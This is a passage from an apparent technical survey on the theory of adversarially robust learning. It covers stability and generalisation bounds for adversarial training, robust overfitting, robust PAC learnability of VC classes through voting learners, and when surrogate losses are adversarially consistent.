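| n² = 2.5 billion | n^(−3/2) ≈ 0.00000009 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

With the first schedule, a smooth clean loss would have stability of order 1/√n, but the bound under attack does not shrink as n grows. The second schedule restores the 1/√n rate and makes the optimisation error small enough. It needs 50,000 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent, and Xing and colleagues call it impractical.

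Poor stability does not always mean a slow rate, however. If the robust loss is convex in the parameters, stochastic gradient descent can visit each example once, so each step uses a fresh estimate of the gradient of the true adversarial risk. If the starting point is within distance D of the best parameters, a textbook argument with step size η = D/(L√n) bounds the expected excess adversarial risk of the averaged parameters by DL/√n. This argument does not require smoothness, so the kinks that hinder the stability proof do not prevent learning in this case. Networks lack the convexity that the argument needs, and they usually train for many passes.

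The term Lη√T does not contain ε, so it does not disappear as the attack weakens. A direct calculation gives a term that does. Let the clean loss be smooth and convex in the parameters, and let its parameter gradient change by at most κ per unit of change in the input. On a shared example, the worst inputs for the two runs can be at most 2ε apart under a Euclidean attack. Each step can then add at most 2κεη to the distance between the runs, which gives

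λ ≤ 2κεηT + 2LηT/n

The first term is again independent of n, but it vanishes at ε = 0 and leaves the clean bound. It also grows with the length of training, which is an argument for stopping early.

Xing and colleagues show that an inexact attack has a similar effect. If the computed perturbation is up to Δ away from the exact one, their stability bound increases by a term of order κΔηT. They also propose adding random noise to the weights and inputs during training to keep the parameters away from the kinks. For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss with normally distributed inputs, they prove that this replaces the persistent term with one that shrinks as n grows and as kinks become less likely along the training path.

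### Which solution gradient descent reaches

When many models fit the training data perfectly under attack, the training algorithm determines which one the user gets. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, identify that model for linear logistic regression under a maximum-norm attack. They assume that some linear classifier has a positive worst-case margin on every training example. The weights then grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with the largest worst-case margin.

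One of their examples has two positive inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with ε = 1/4. Standard training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which has the largest clean margin but a worst-case margin of 0.22. Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate and has a worst-case margin of 0.25.

Li and colleagues had proved such convergence only for step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size and improve the rate at which the distance to the limit shrinks from 1/√(log t) to log log t / log t, where t is the number of steps. In the example, this rate is exact in the limit. It is very slow, falling only from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.15 after a billion.

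Knowing the limit makes it possible to bound the adversarial error of the classifier that training approaches. If some direction has a worst-case margin of at least γ over the whole distribution, the limiting direction has at least that margin on every training sample. The linear complexity bound then limits its adversarial error to

(2R + ε√d)/(γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This covers the limit, not a run that stops after finitely many steps. On a fixed dataset, the training loss falls roughly like 1/t. But for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss remains above its infimum by a positive amount that depends only on the radius. No single stopping time therefore guarantees a small optimisation error on every dataset.

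### Robust overfitting

The gap between training and test performance is much larger under attack. Yin and colleagues cite an early CIFAR-10 result in which a network trained by Mądry and colleagues correctly classified about 96% of the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images.

In 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported a similar gap for VGG-19, an older convolutional network, on the same dataset with a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. The table gives error rates in percent.

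| Training method | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Standard | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The standard network has no gap under attack because it fails on every image. Xiao and colleagues also cite Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) for a robust accuracy of about 80% in training and 60% in testing. Compared with the early result, the gap fell from 49 to 20 percentage points. Of that 29-point drop, only 13 points came from better test accuracy and the other 16 from a poorer fit to the training data.

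Robust overfitting in the narrow sense means that the adversarial test error rises while the adversarial training error keeps falling. Detecting it requires test results from several stages of training, so a large gap between the two errors at the end of training does not prove that training went on too long.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to two factors in their bound. The first is the product of the weight norms divided by the margin, which is larger after adversarial training in their experiments. The second is the part of the bound that does not depend on the trained weights, which they call unavoidable. Their evidence that this part is larger under attack is weak, because they compare an adversarial bound that contains the width h with a clean bound that does not. Most of the difference therefore comes from the methods of proof. The attack itself only increases the input norm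 from R to R + ε√d, which is from 28 to 29.7 for typical CIFAR-10 images.

Their tests of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, support the first factor to some extent. At first, stronger decay reduced the weight norms and the gap. It also raised the training error, and at a decay of 0.009 the training and test errors both reached 90%, the level of random guessing with ten classes. The smallest norm product under adversarial training was 6.0 × 10¹², compared with 1.9 × 10¹² for standard training. These results show that the norms and the gap are correlated, but not that large norms cause the gap.

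Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 on samples of five sizes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The results give some information about the rate in n.

| Training images | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test error, standard training (%) | 74 | 56 | 46 | 40 | 37 |
| Adversarial test error, adversarial training (%) | 88 | 85 | 83 | 82 | 81 |

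Five times as much data halved the clean error but lowered the adversarial error by only seven percentage points. A curve of the form a + C/√n passes within one point of all five adversarial errors and levels off at about 75%, but a curve with n^(−1/4) in place of 1/√n fits them just as well and levels off at about 67%. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether the adversarial error converges at the slower rate or to the higher limit.

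### How informative the bounds are at real scale

None of these bounds gives a useful number for a network of realistic size. Xiao and colleagues calculate bounds above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, although the error being bounded is at most 1. They call this the main limitation of their work and note that norm-based bounds have the same problem when there is no attack.

The covering bound can be useless even without large weight norms. For a three-layer network with a million weights and L(R + ε)P of only 1, the bound on the complexity is still about 159 at n = 50,000, and reducing it to 1 would take 1.3 billion examples. The earlier bound, which came from counting the possible settings of a million 32-bit weights, was about 15, which is also useless but about ten times smaller.

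A test set gives a far better estimate for a network that has already been trained. With 10,000 fresh images, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, as calculated earlier for a single fixed model. A stronger attack could find more errors, so an upper bound on the adversarial risk requires a certificate that no perturbation of a given image changes its label. A test set also gives no estimate of how the error would change with a larger training sample.

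### Overfitted networks that still generalise

A network can fit every training example under attack and still have an adversarial risk close to the best possible. The proof starts from a ReLU network g that has low adversarial risk but fails on some of the training examples under a maximum-norm attack. For each failed example xᵢ, the proof adds a correction to the score of g. The correction is constant within distance ε of xᵢ and falls linearly to zero over a further short distance τ. Its sign matches the label, and it is large enough to outweigh g. A ReLU network can compute this correction exactly.

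If training examples with different labels are more than 2ε + τ apart, no correction interferes with an example of the other class, so the corrected network has zero adversarial training error. The corrections can affect a test input only if it lies within 2ε + τ of a failed training example. They therefore raise the adversarial risk by at most q, the probability that a test input lies this close.

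Suppose that g has an adversarial risk of 30% and q is 1%. The corrected network has a risk of at most 31%, although its training error is zero and its generalisation gap may be as large as 31 percentage points. Norm-based bounds would not help identify this network as good, because the steep edges of the corrections require weights that grow like 1/τ.

The construction proves that such networks exist, but not that adversarial training finds them. VGG-19 fitted almost all of its training images under attack and misclassified 59% of the test images. The models from 2020 and 2021 fitted the training data less closely and misclassified about 40%.

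## Classes that can be learned but not by adversarial training

The 1/√n guarantees for linear classifiers and neural networks do not extend to every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The counterexample by Montasser and colleagues is a very simple class on which adversarial training fails but a different kind of learner succeeds. Two papers from 2026 show that such a learner needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

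### VC dimension and PAC learning

For classifiers with two labels, the usual measure of a class's size is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. For example, the classifiers on the line that predict + inside one interval and − outside it shatter any two points. They cannot shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

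In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the risk of the fitted classifier must be within α of the lowest risk in the class F with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size needed may depend on α, δ and F, but not on the distribution. If F has VC dimension V, the best learners need on the order of V/α examples in the realizable case and V/α² in the agnostic case, where every classifier in F may have positive risk, leaving out the terms in δ. Standard training comes within a logarithmic factor of these sample sizes, so it learns every class of finite VC dimension. Robust PAC learning is defined the same way, with adversarial risk in place of clean risk.

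A proper learner, such as adversarial training over F, always returns a member of F, while an improper learner may return any classifier. A learner that returns a majority vote of members of F is usually improper. For example, the majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 3 labels points + between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, but − between 1 and 2, which no single interval does.

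### How an attack makes a simple class complex

Uniform convergence of the adversarial error depends on the VC dimension of the robust losses. This dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which the classifiers in F produce every pattern of robust errors. Without an attack it equals V, but an attack can make it much larger.

Suppose there are positive examples at 0 and 10 on the line, with ε = 1. Four classifiers predict + everywhere except at the points listed.

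| Classifier | Predicts − only at | Robust loss at 0 | Robust loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | no point | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | −0.5 and 9.5 | 1 | 1 |

All four classifiers have zero clean loss on both examples. The classifiers have VC dimension 1, because each exceptional point belongs to only one of them. If one classifier labels two points −, every other classifier labels both +, so no classifier gives them different labels. But the robust losses show all four patterns on the two examples, so the VC dimension of the robust losses is 2.

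Montasser and colleagues extend this to m inputs and 2^m classifiers, one for each pattern of robust errors. Each classifier has its own exceptional points, placed within ε of the inputs on which it should fail. Classifiers never have to share these points, because a ball contains infinitely many. The class still has VC dimension 1, but its robust losses have VC dimension m. Combining such classes for every m makes the VC dimension of the robust losses infinite.

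### Why every proper learner fails

When the robust losses have a large dimension, the proof that adversarial training works no longer applies, but training may still work. In the table, a learner could always choose h₀₀, which has no robust errors. The counterexample therefore excludes classifiers like h₀₀.

Its smallest version has three inputs, 0, 10 and 20, again with ε = 1. The class contains three classifiers, A, B and C, which predict + everywhere except at 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5 respectively. The data come from two of the three inputs with equal probability, always with the label +, and the learner does not know which input is missing. If 20 is missing, C has zero adversarial risk, while A and B each have an adversarial risk of 1/2.

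Suppose the sample is a single example at 0. This rules out A, but B and C both fit the example under attack. One has zero adversarial risk and the other has 1/2, and the sample gives no information about which. Averaged over the two possibilities, any proper learner has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

In the general version there are 3m inputs, every classifier fails under attack on exactly m of them, and the data come from an unknown set of 2m of these inputs. After m examples, a proper learner must return a classifier that fails on m inputs. At best, the learner has seen none of these m inputs, but each unseen input is one of the 2m with probability at least 1/2. On average, the classifier therefore fails on at least m/2 of the 2m inputs, which again gives an adversarial risk of at least 1/4, although some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk.

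With a fixed m, the construction only shows that proper learners fail on samples of up to m examples. The full class therefore contains a separate block of 3m inputs for every m. The classifiers of one block predict − at all inputs of the other blocks, so they are useless there. The VC dimension is still at most 1. For every sample size n and every proper learner, block n has a distribution on which the learner fails with n examples. This includes adversarial training with any surrogate loss or penalty, provided that the fitted model belongs to the class.

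The distribution in this construction depends on the learner and on n. If we instead fix one of these distributions and let the sample grow, it eventually contains all 2m inputs, and then only the classifier with zero adversarial risk fits them. Adversarial training is therefore consistent for each distribution in the construction. But the worst expected excess risk over all of these distributions is at least 1/4 at every n, so no convergence rate holds uniformly over them.

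### Learning by majority vote

In the three-input example, a majority vote among A, B and C has zero adversarial risk, because two of the three are right at every exceptional point. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner of this kind, for any perturbation sets.

1. Run adversarial training on every subset of about V training examples and collect the fitted classifiers.

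2. Replace the training inputs with all their perturbations. Many perturbations get the same labels from every collected classifier, so keep one from each such group. This leaves a finite set.

3. Apply boosting to this set. In each round, choose a collected classifier with a weighted error below 1/3, then give more weight to the points it gets wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every perturbation of every training input.

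4. Keep a selection of about V* of the chosen classifiers, for which the majority is still right everywhere.

Here V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in F whose predictions show every possible pattern as the input varies. It is always below 2^(V+1), and for some classes it is nearly that large.

The final vote depends on only k training examples, where k is of order V·V*, and it classifies the other n − k correctly under attack. Those examples act as a test set. Allowing for the choice of the k examples gives an adversarial risk of at most

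(k log n + log(1/δ)) / (n − k)

The required sample size is therefore V·V*/α up to logarithmic factors, which can be exponential in V.

Two independent papers removed the factor V*. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, runs adversarial training on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use all 2^n subsets of the sample instead, and their proof for the realizable case is a short counting argument.

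1. Leave out each example in turn and let the subsets of the others vote. Let q be the number of left-out examples on which the vote fails under attack. For each of these, fix a perturbation zᵢ that fools the vote.

2. At least half of the subsets without example i then give a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Every subset with example i gives a classifier that is right there, because adversarial training fits its own examples under attack. An error at zᵢ therefore implies that the subset omits example i.

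3. Averaged over all subsets, the fitted classifiers are wrong at a quarter or more of the q fixed points. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 points or more.

4. By ordinary VC theory, F can produce at most (eq/V)^V patterns of errors on q fixed points, if q is at least V. One pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/V)^V) subsets. But these subsets all omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(n − q/5) such subsets.

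5. Together, these two counts give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V, which is impossible for q above 60V.

The expected adversarial risk is therefore at most 60V/n. Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from many initial segments of the sample to get a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Ordinary VC theory applies in step 4 because the perturbations are fixed before we count the classifiers' errors. It does not apply to a single adversarially trained classifier, because the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each classifier. To make the vote wrong, one perturbation has to fool at least half of the classifiers.

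The table gives the sample sizes that suffice for an excess adversarial risk of α, again without the terms in δ.

| Learner | Realizable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary learner, no attack | V/α | V/α² |
| Any proper learner, hardest class | No finite number | No finite number |
| Boosting, Montasser and colleagues | V·V*/α, times logarithms | V·V*/α², times logarithms |
| Resampling, Montasser | V/α | V/α², times logarithms |
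| All subsets, Hanneke and Shaeiri | V/α | V/α² |

With n examples, the last row corresponds to an excess risk of order V/n in the realizable case and √(V/n) in the agnostic case. The attack changes neither the exponent of n nor the order of the constant, and Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase the order of the distribution-free sample complexity. This conclusion compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest for ordinary learning. On a particular distribution, robust learning may still need far more examples.

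The remaining difficulty is computational. Montasser's method needs on the order of V* + log(1/δ) runs of adversarial training, which can all happen in parallel. He also proves that some classes require at least V* runs if the learner can access the class only through adversarial training. With fewer runs, the adversarial risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data there is. In his hard classes V* equals 2^(V+1) − 1, so a VC dimension of 10 requires at least 2,047 runs. Without an attack, a vote among three fitted classifiers is enough for the optimal rate. Many common classes need far fewer runs than the hard ones, and for linear classifiers V* equals V.

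### Classes on which adversarial training works

Adversarial training succeeds whenever the robust losses have a finite VC dimension. Linear classifiers are an example because an attack does not increase their VC dimension. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) proves this for any attack that adds a vector from a fixed bounded set that is convex and symmetric about zero, such as a ball in any of the usual norms. For linear classifiers with an intercept on d-dimensional inputs, the VC dimension under such an attack is d + 1.

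A slightly weaker bound is easy to derive. A linear classifier classifies (x, y) correctly under attack if y(w·x + b) exceeds c, where c is ε times the dual norm of w. If we let c vary freely, this is a linear condition on the d + 2 numbers in w, b and c, so the dimension is at most d + 2. For other classes, Cullina and colleagues show that an attack can make the dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

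Adversarial training also works if each perturbation set has at most k members. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) obtained a sample size of order V·k log k/α², and a later version reduced the factor k log k to about log k. The factor is logarithmic because the labels at the kn perturbed points determine a classifier's robust losses on n examples, and F can label those points in at most (ekn/V)^V ways. If the robust losses shatter n examples, then 2^n cannot exceed this number. For V = 10, this limits n to 153 when k = 1,000 and to 260 when k = 1,000,000.

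Digital images technically belong to this case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attack of 8/255 can set each to at most 17 levels, so k is at most 17^3,072. The VC dimension of the robust losses is then at most about 12,600 times V, which is finite but far too large for a useful guarantee. A factor of order log k is sometimes unavoidable for proper learners, as Montasser and colleagues note, but voting avoids it. Their construction needs about 2^m spare points in each perturbation set to reach dimension m, so with k points it can reach a dimension of about log₂ k.

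### Which classes are robustly learnable

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. In the earlier example of an attacker who can replace any input with any other, the class of all classifiers can have infinite VC dimension, but the learner only has to choose between the two constant classifiers.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for robust learnability. They build a graph in which each vertex is a dataset of n examples that some classifier in F fits under attack. An edge joins two datasets that differ in one example, if the differing examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. A learner's prediction at an input in the overlap can be correct for only one of the two datasets, so a learning rule corresponds to choosing a direction for every edge. They use the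 best choice of directions to define a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable. Dividing this dimension by α gives the sample size needed in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is at most of order V, as the three had conjectured in 2022.

According to the same paper, adversarial training is also limited because it uses only the perturbation sets of the training inputs. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, one always positive and one always negative, with a third point between them that the attacker can reach from only one of the two. F contains every labelling of these middle points. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can label each middle point correctly without any data, but one that knows only those of the training inputs has to guess for unseen pairs. With n examples from 3n equally likely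 pairs, the second learner's expected adversarial risk is at least 1/6, even if it takes a majority vote. This does not contradict the theorems about voting, because F has infinite VC dimension. If the perturbation sets are norm balls of known radius, the learner knows all of them, so the problem arises only if the sets vary unpredictably between inputs.

### Competing against a larger radius

Before the 2026 results, researchers had tried to reduce the sample size by relaxing the benchmark. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proposed the main version in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022). The attacker still has radius ε, but the learner only has to match the lowest risk in the class at a larger radius:

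R(fₙ, ε) ≤ min over f in F of R(f, (1 + γ)ε) + α

The relaxation barely weakens the guarantee if a slightly stronger attack hardly raises the lowest adversarial risk. In the earlier two-point example, where that risk jumps from 0 to 0.4 at ε = 0.5, a 5% tolerance makes the guarantee much weaker at ε = 0.48.

Tolerance does not make proper learning possible in general. In the counterexample, we can move the inputs more than 2(1 + γ)ε apart and keep the exceptional points within ε of them. The best classifier then has zero adversarial risk even at the larger radius, but a proper learner still fails at radius ε. Learning therefore requires either further conditions or an improper learner. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) uses a variant of adversarial training that works under geometric regularity conditions. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*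 (2025) needs no such conditions on the class and uses simple learners that are almost proper. Its sample size is nearly linear in V but also grows with d and log(1 + 1/γ). The voting methods of 2026 avoid both factors and need no tolerance, so the main remaining advantage of tolerance is a simpler classifier.

Another relaxation lets the learner ignore a small share ρ of each perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes this reduces the required sample size from order log(1/ρ)/α² to order 1/α². A classifier that errs at only a few isolated points in each perturbation set would count as robust under this definition, but an attacker who can find those points would still defeat it.

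### How much the counterexample matters in practice

The perturbation sets in the counterexample are ordinary balls of radius ε, and the inputs only have to be far enough apart. The class, however, is highly artificial. Its classifiers fail at isolated points, and within a block no two of them fail at the same point. The class also omits the simple classifier that predicts + everywhere.

The counterexample does not extend to neural networks with a fixed architecture and bounded weights, because their robust losses have a complexity of order 1/√n when the loss function has bounded slope. It does show that a guarantee for adversarial training has to come from the complexity of the robust losses, since a small VC dimension for the classifiers themselves is not enough. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any specific class of networks has a large gap between proper and improper learning.

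Montasser sees the counterexample as a theoretical parallel to the large robust generalisation gaps in experiments. This is suggestive at most, because the gap can also be large when the fitted network is close to the best in its class. A more direct test would compare one adversarially trained network with a vote among networks trained on different subsets of the same data, at several sample sizes. If the vote's advantage persisted as n grew, proper learning might be part of the problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri similarly ask whether their kind of voting could improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting in practice, but leave the question to future work.

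## When a surrogate loss leads to the wrong classifier

The voting methods rely on adversarial training that minimises the number of errors under attack. That problem is NP-hard for most classes of models, so training instead minimises a surrogate loss φ(y·f(x)), such as the logistic or hinge loss, which decreases as the margin y·f(x) grows. Under attack, the most common surrogates can lead to a high error even with unlimited data. Unless we name a class of models, we assume the learner may use any function.

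### Why surrogates work without an attack

Without an attack, the learner can choose the score at each input separately. If an input has a positive label with probability p, a score of α has the expected loss

pφ(α) + (1 − p)φ(−α)

At α = 0 the slope of this expression is (2p − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and p is above one half, the expected loss falls as the score rises from zero. If φ is also convex, the best score is positive, so its sign predicts the more likely label. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) cites Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's theorem that a convex loss is consistent for the clean error exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 at zero and the hinge loss has slope −1, so both are consistent.

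When p is exactly one half, a score of zero minimises the expected loss of every convex φ, so a score very close to zero is almost optimal whatever its sign. This is harmless without an attack, because either label is wrong half the time.

### The counterexample

Suppose the two classes are equally likely and both have the uniform distribution on the interval from −ε to ε. The input then carries no information about the label. A constant prediction has an error of one half, with or without an attack, and no classifier can do better. Now consider the functions

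f_k(x) = 1/k for x ≥ 0, and −1/k for x < 0

Every input in the interval except the endpoint ε, which has probability zero, is within ε of both a point with a positive score and a point with a negative score. The attacker can therefore move every positive example to a score of −1/k and every negative example to a score of 1/k. The loss is φ(−1/k) in both cases, so the adversarial surrogate risk is also φ(−1/k). For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 at k = 10 and 0.698 at k = 100, and it tends to φ(0) = log 2, about 0.693, as k grows.

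No function has an adversarial surrogate risk below φ(0), because the adversarial risk is at least the clean risk and, by convexity, ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) is at least φ(0) for every score α. The functions f_k therefore minimise the adversarial surrogate risk in the limit, but their adversarial error is 1 for every k, twice that of a constant prediction.

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. The failure is easy to miss if one looks only at exact minimisers. The limit of f_k is the zero function. If we assign a score of zero to one fixed class, this function predicts the same label everywhere, and its adversarial error is one half, which is optimal.

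### A condition for consistency on every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found exactly which losses avoid this problem. They assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and never increasing, and that it tends to zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

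inf over α of ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0)

In other words, at a tie it must be cheaper to commit to one of the labels than to give a score of zero.

| Loss | φ(α) | Infimum at a tie | φ(0) | Consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−α)) | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(α)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 1/(1 + exp(α − 1)) | 0.5 | 0.73 | Yes |
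| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

A nonconvex loss can also fail, as the ordinary sigmoid does. The constant score ρ has a ρ-margin loss of 0 when the label is positive and 1 when it is negative, for an average of one half. In the counterexample, f_k has a ρ-margin loss of 1 on every attacked example, so the functions f_k no longer come close to the minimum loss.

The proof that the condition is sufficient compares the attacker's best response to f_k with a single fixed attack.

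1. By a minimax theorem, the attacker can move each example by at most ε, before seeing the classifier, so that the lowest clean surrogate risk on the moved data equals the lowest adversarial surrogate risk on the original data. The same attack is optimal for counting errors.

2. If the adversarial surrogate risk of f_k tends to its minimum, f_k must also minimise the clean surrogate risk on the moved data in the limit. In addition, the fixed attack must become as damaging to f_k, measured by the surrogate, as the attacker's best response.

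3. A score of zero costs φ(0) whatever p is. The lowest possible cost is highest at p = ½, and the condition puts even that value below φ(0). Scores near zero are therefore clearly suboptimal at every p, so almost all the moved data have scores outside some interval from −c to c.

4. Take a positive example that the fixed attack moves to a score above c. If another perturbation could bring its score to zero or below, that perturbation would raise the loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c). By step 2, this can happen only for a vanishing share of examples. The same reasoning applies to negative examples, so the fixed attack is also nearly the worst one for the number of errors. Since the loss is consistent without an attack, f_k reaches the lowest error on the moved data.

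For a convex loss, step 3 fails at p = ½.

### Ties and uniqueness

Frank and Niles-Weed had claimed in a 2022 theorem that every loss that is consistent for the clean error is also adversarially consistent if the data have a density. The counterexample contradicts this, because its data are uniformly distributed and so have a density. In their proof, they check that a function is optimal on the data moved by the fixed attack, but not that this attack is the worst one for that function. In the counterexample, the two classes still coincide after the fixed attack, so every function has an error of 1/2 on the moved data, but the attacker's best response to f_k raises the error to 1.

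Frank later proved that, for a distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent for the clean error is also adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible adversarial error. It is unique up to degeneracy if, whenever two classifiers achieve that error, so does every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree with each other.

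In the earlier example with densities 1/5 and 3/5, predicting − on any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 left the adversarial error unchanged, so those classifiers are equivalent. In the counterexample, "always +" and "always −" are both optimal, but they are not equivalent, because the classifier that predicts + only for x ≥ 0 lies between them and has an adversarial error of 1. Uniqueness up to degeneracy also means ties have probability zero after an optimal attack.

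For two equally likely normal classes with the same standard deviation, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means of −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 1.25, the attacker can shift both classes so that they coincide, and a constant prediction has the lowest adversarial error, 0.50. The functions f_k again approach the minimum of the adversarial logistic risk, but their adversarial error is 0.60. If the classes have the same mean and different variances, uniqueness holds for every ε.

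The failure in the first normal example depends on the classes being exactly balanced. If one class makes up 60% of the data, p is 0.6 at every input once the attacker has made the two distributions coincide. Then there are no ties, and the logistic loss is adversarially consistent.

Frank's argument also limits the damage that ties can do. For any loss that is consistent without an attack, driving the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum leads to an adversarial error of at most

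lowest adversarial error + ½ × probability of a tie after the optimal attack

Ties alone contribute half their probability to the lowest adversarial error, so the limit is at most twice that error, and the counterexample reaches this bound.

### Calibration and restricted classes

Much of the earlier work studied a simpler property, calibration. A loss is calibrated if nearly minimising the expected surrogate loss at a single input also nearly minimises the expected error there. Meunier and colleagues recall that calibration and consistency are equivalent when there is no attack and all functions are available. An attack links neighbouring inputs, because the score at one point can affect the robust loss of many examples. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) point out in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that, for the same reason, one cannot construct the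 adversarial Bayes classifier input by input. Calibration is still necessary for consistency under attack, but it may not be sufficient.

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. If the weights have Euclidean length 1 and the attack is Euclidean with radius ε, any input with a score between −ε and ε counts as an error whichever label it has. When both labels are equally likely, the expected value of a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, where the expected adversarial error is 1. A score beyond ε in either direction would reduce that error to one half. The paper recommended certain non-convex losses instead and claimed that these are consistent.

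Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended the negative result to generalised linear models and networks with one hidden layer. They also refuted the consistency claim by showing that, within a restricted class of functions, calibration does not guarantee consistency and no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions on the distribution. This is compatible with the consistency of the ρ-margin loss, which holds over the class of all functions.

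This example shows how a surrogate loss can lead to the wrong classifier when the function class is restricted. Let F consist of the functions f(x) = x − t for all thresholds t. Positive examples make up 60% of the data and are all at 0.2. Negative examples are all at 0, and ε is 0.05. The table gives the adversarial risks for the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1.

| Threshold t | Adversarial ρ-margin risk | Adversarial error |
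|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| −0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The threshold 0.1 classifies every example correctly under attack, but its worst-case margins are only 0.05, so its surrogate loss is high. Minimising the surrogate over F sacrifices accuracy on the negative examples to obtain large margins on the positive ones. Choosing ρ = 0.05, or allowing steeper functions, solves the problem.

Awasthi and colleagues obtain consistency for the ρ-margin loss if the class attains the surrogate's minimum, together with some further conditions. Frank and Niles-Weed give a version for classes that come close. If the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk in F is within b of the lowest for any function, then

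excess adversarial error within F ≤ excess adversarial ρ-margin risk within F + b

In the example b is 0.4, and the bound holds with equality at t = −0.85.

The three groups also disagree about definitions. Meunier and colleagues criticise the other two for counting a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention the zero function has an error of 1 even without an attack, although a classifier that uses its sign would predict one of the labels and be right on some examples. Meunier and colleagues show that, when all functions are allowed, a calibrated loss must be consistent without an attack and must not have its minimum at zero when both labels are equally likely. With mild extra assumptions, these conditions are also sufficient. They are essentially the same as the condition Frank and Niles-Weed later found for consistency.

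### From surrogate excess to excess error

Consistency does not guarantee a rate of convergence. Even if the adversarial surrogate risk is within C/√n of its minimum, the rate at which the adversarial error approaches its own minimum depends on the loss and the distribution.

The ρ-margin loss keeps the rate. At every p, its lowest expected loss is min(p, 1 − p), the same as the lowest expected error. By the minimax theorem, the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk therefore equals the lowest adversarial error. The ρ-margin loss is also never smaller than the error count. Subtracting the common minimum gives the bound of Frank and Niles-Weed:

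excess adversarial error ≤ excess adversarial ρ-margin risk

Convex losses need assumptions about the data. If some classifier has zero adversarial error, Frank proves that the excess adversarial error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss this is a factor of 1.44. If p differs from one half by at least c everywhere after an optimal attack, the factor is

2.62 / (φ(0) − lowest expected surrogate loss at p = ½ − c)

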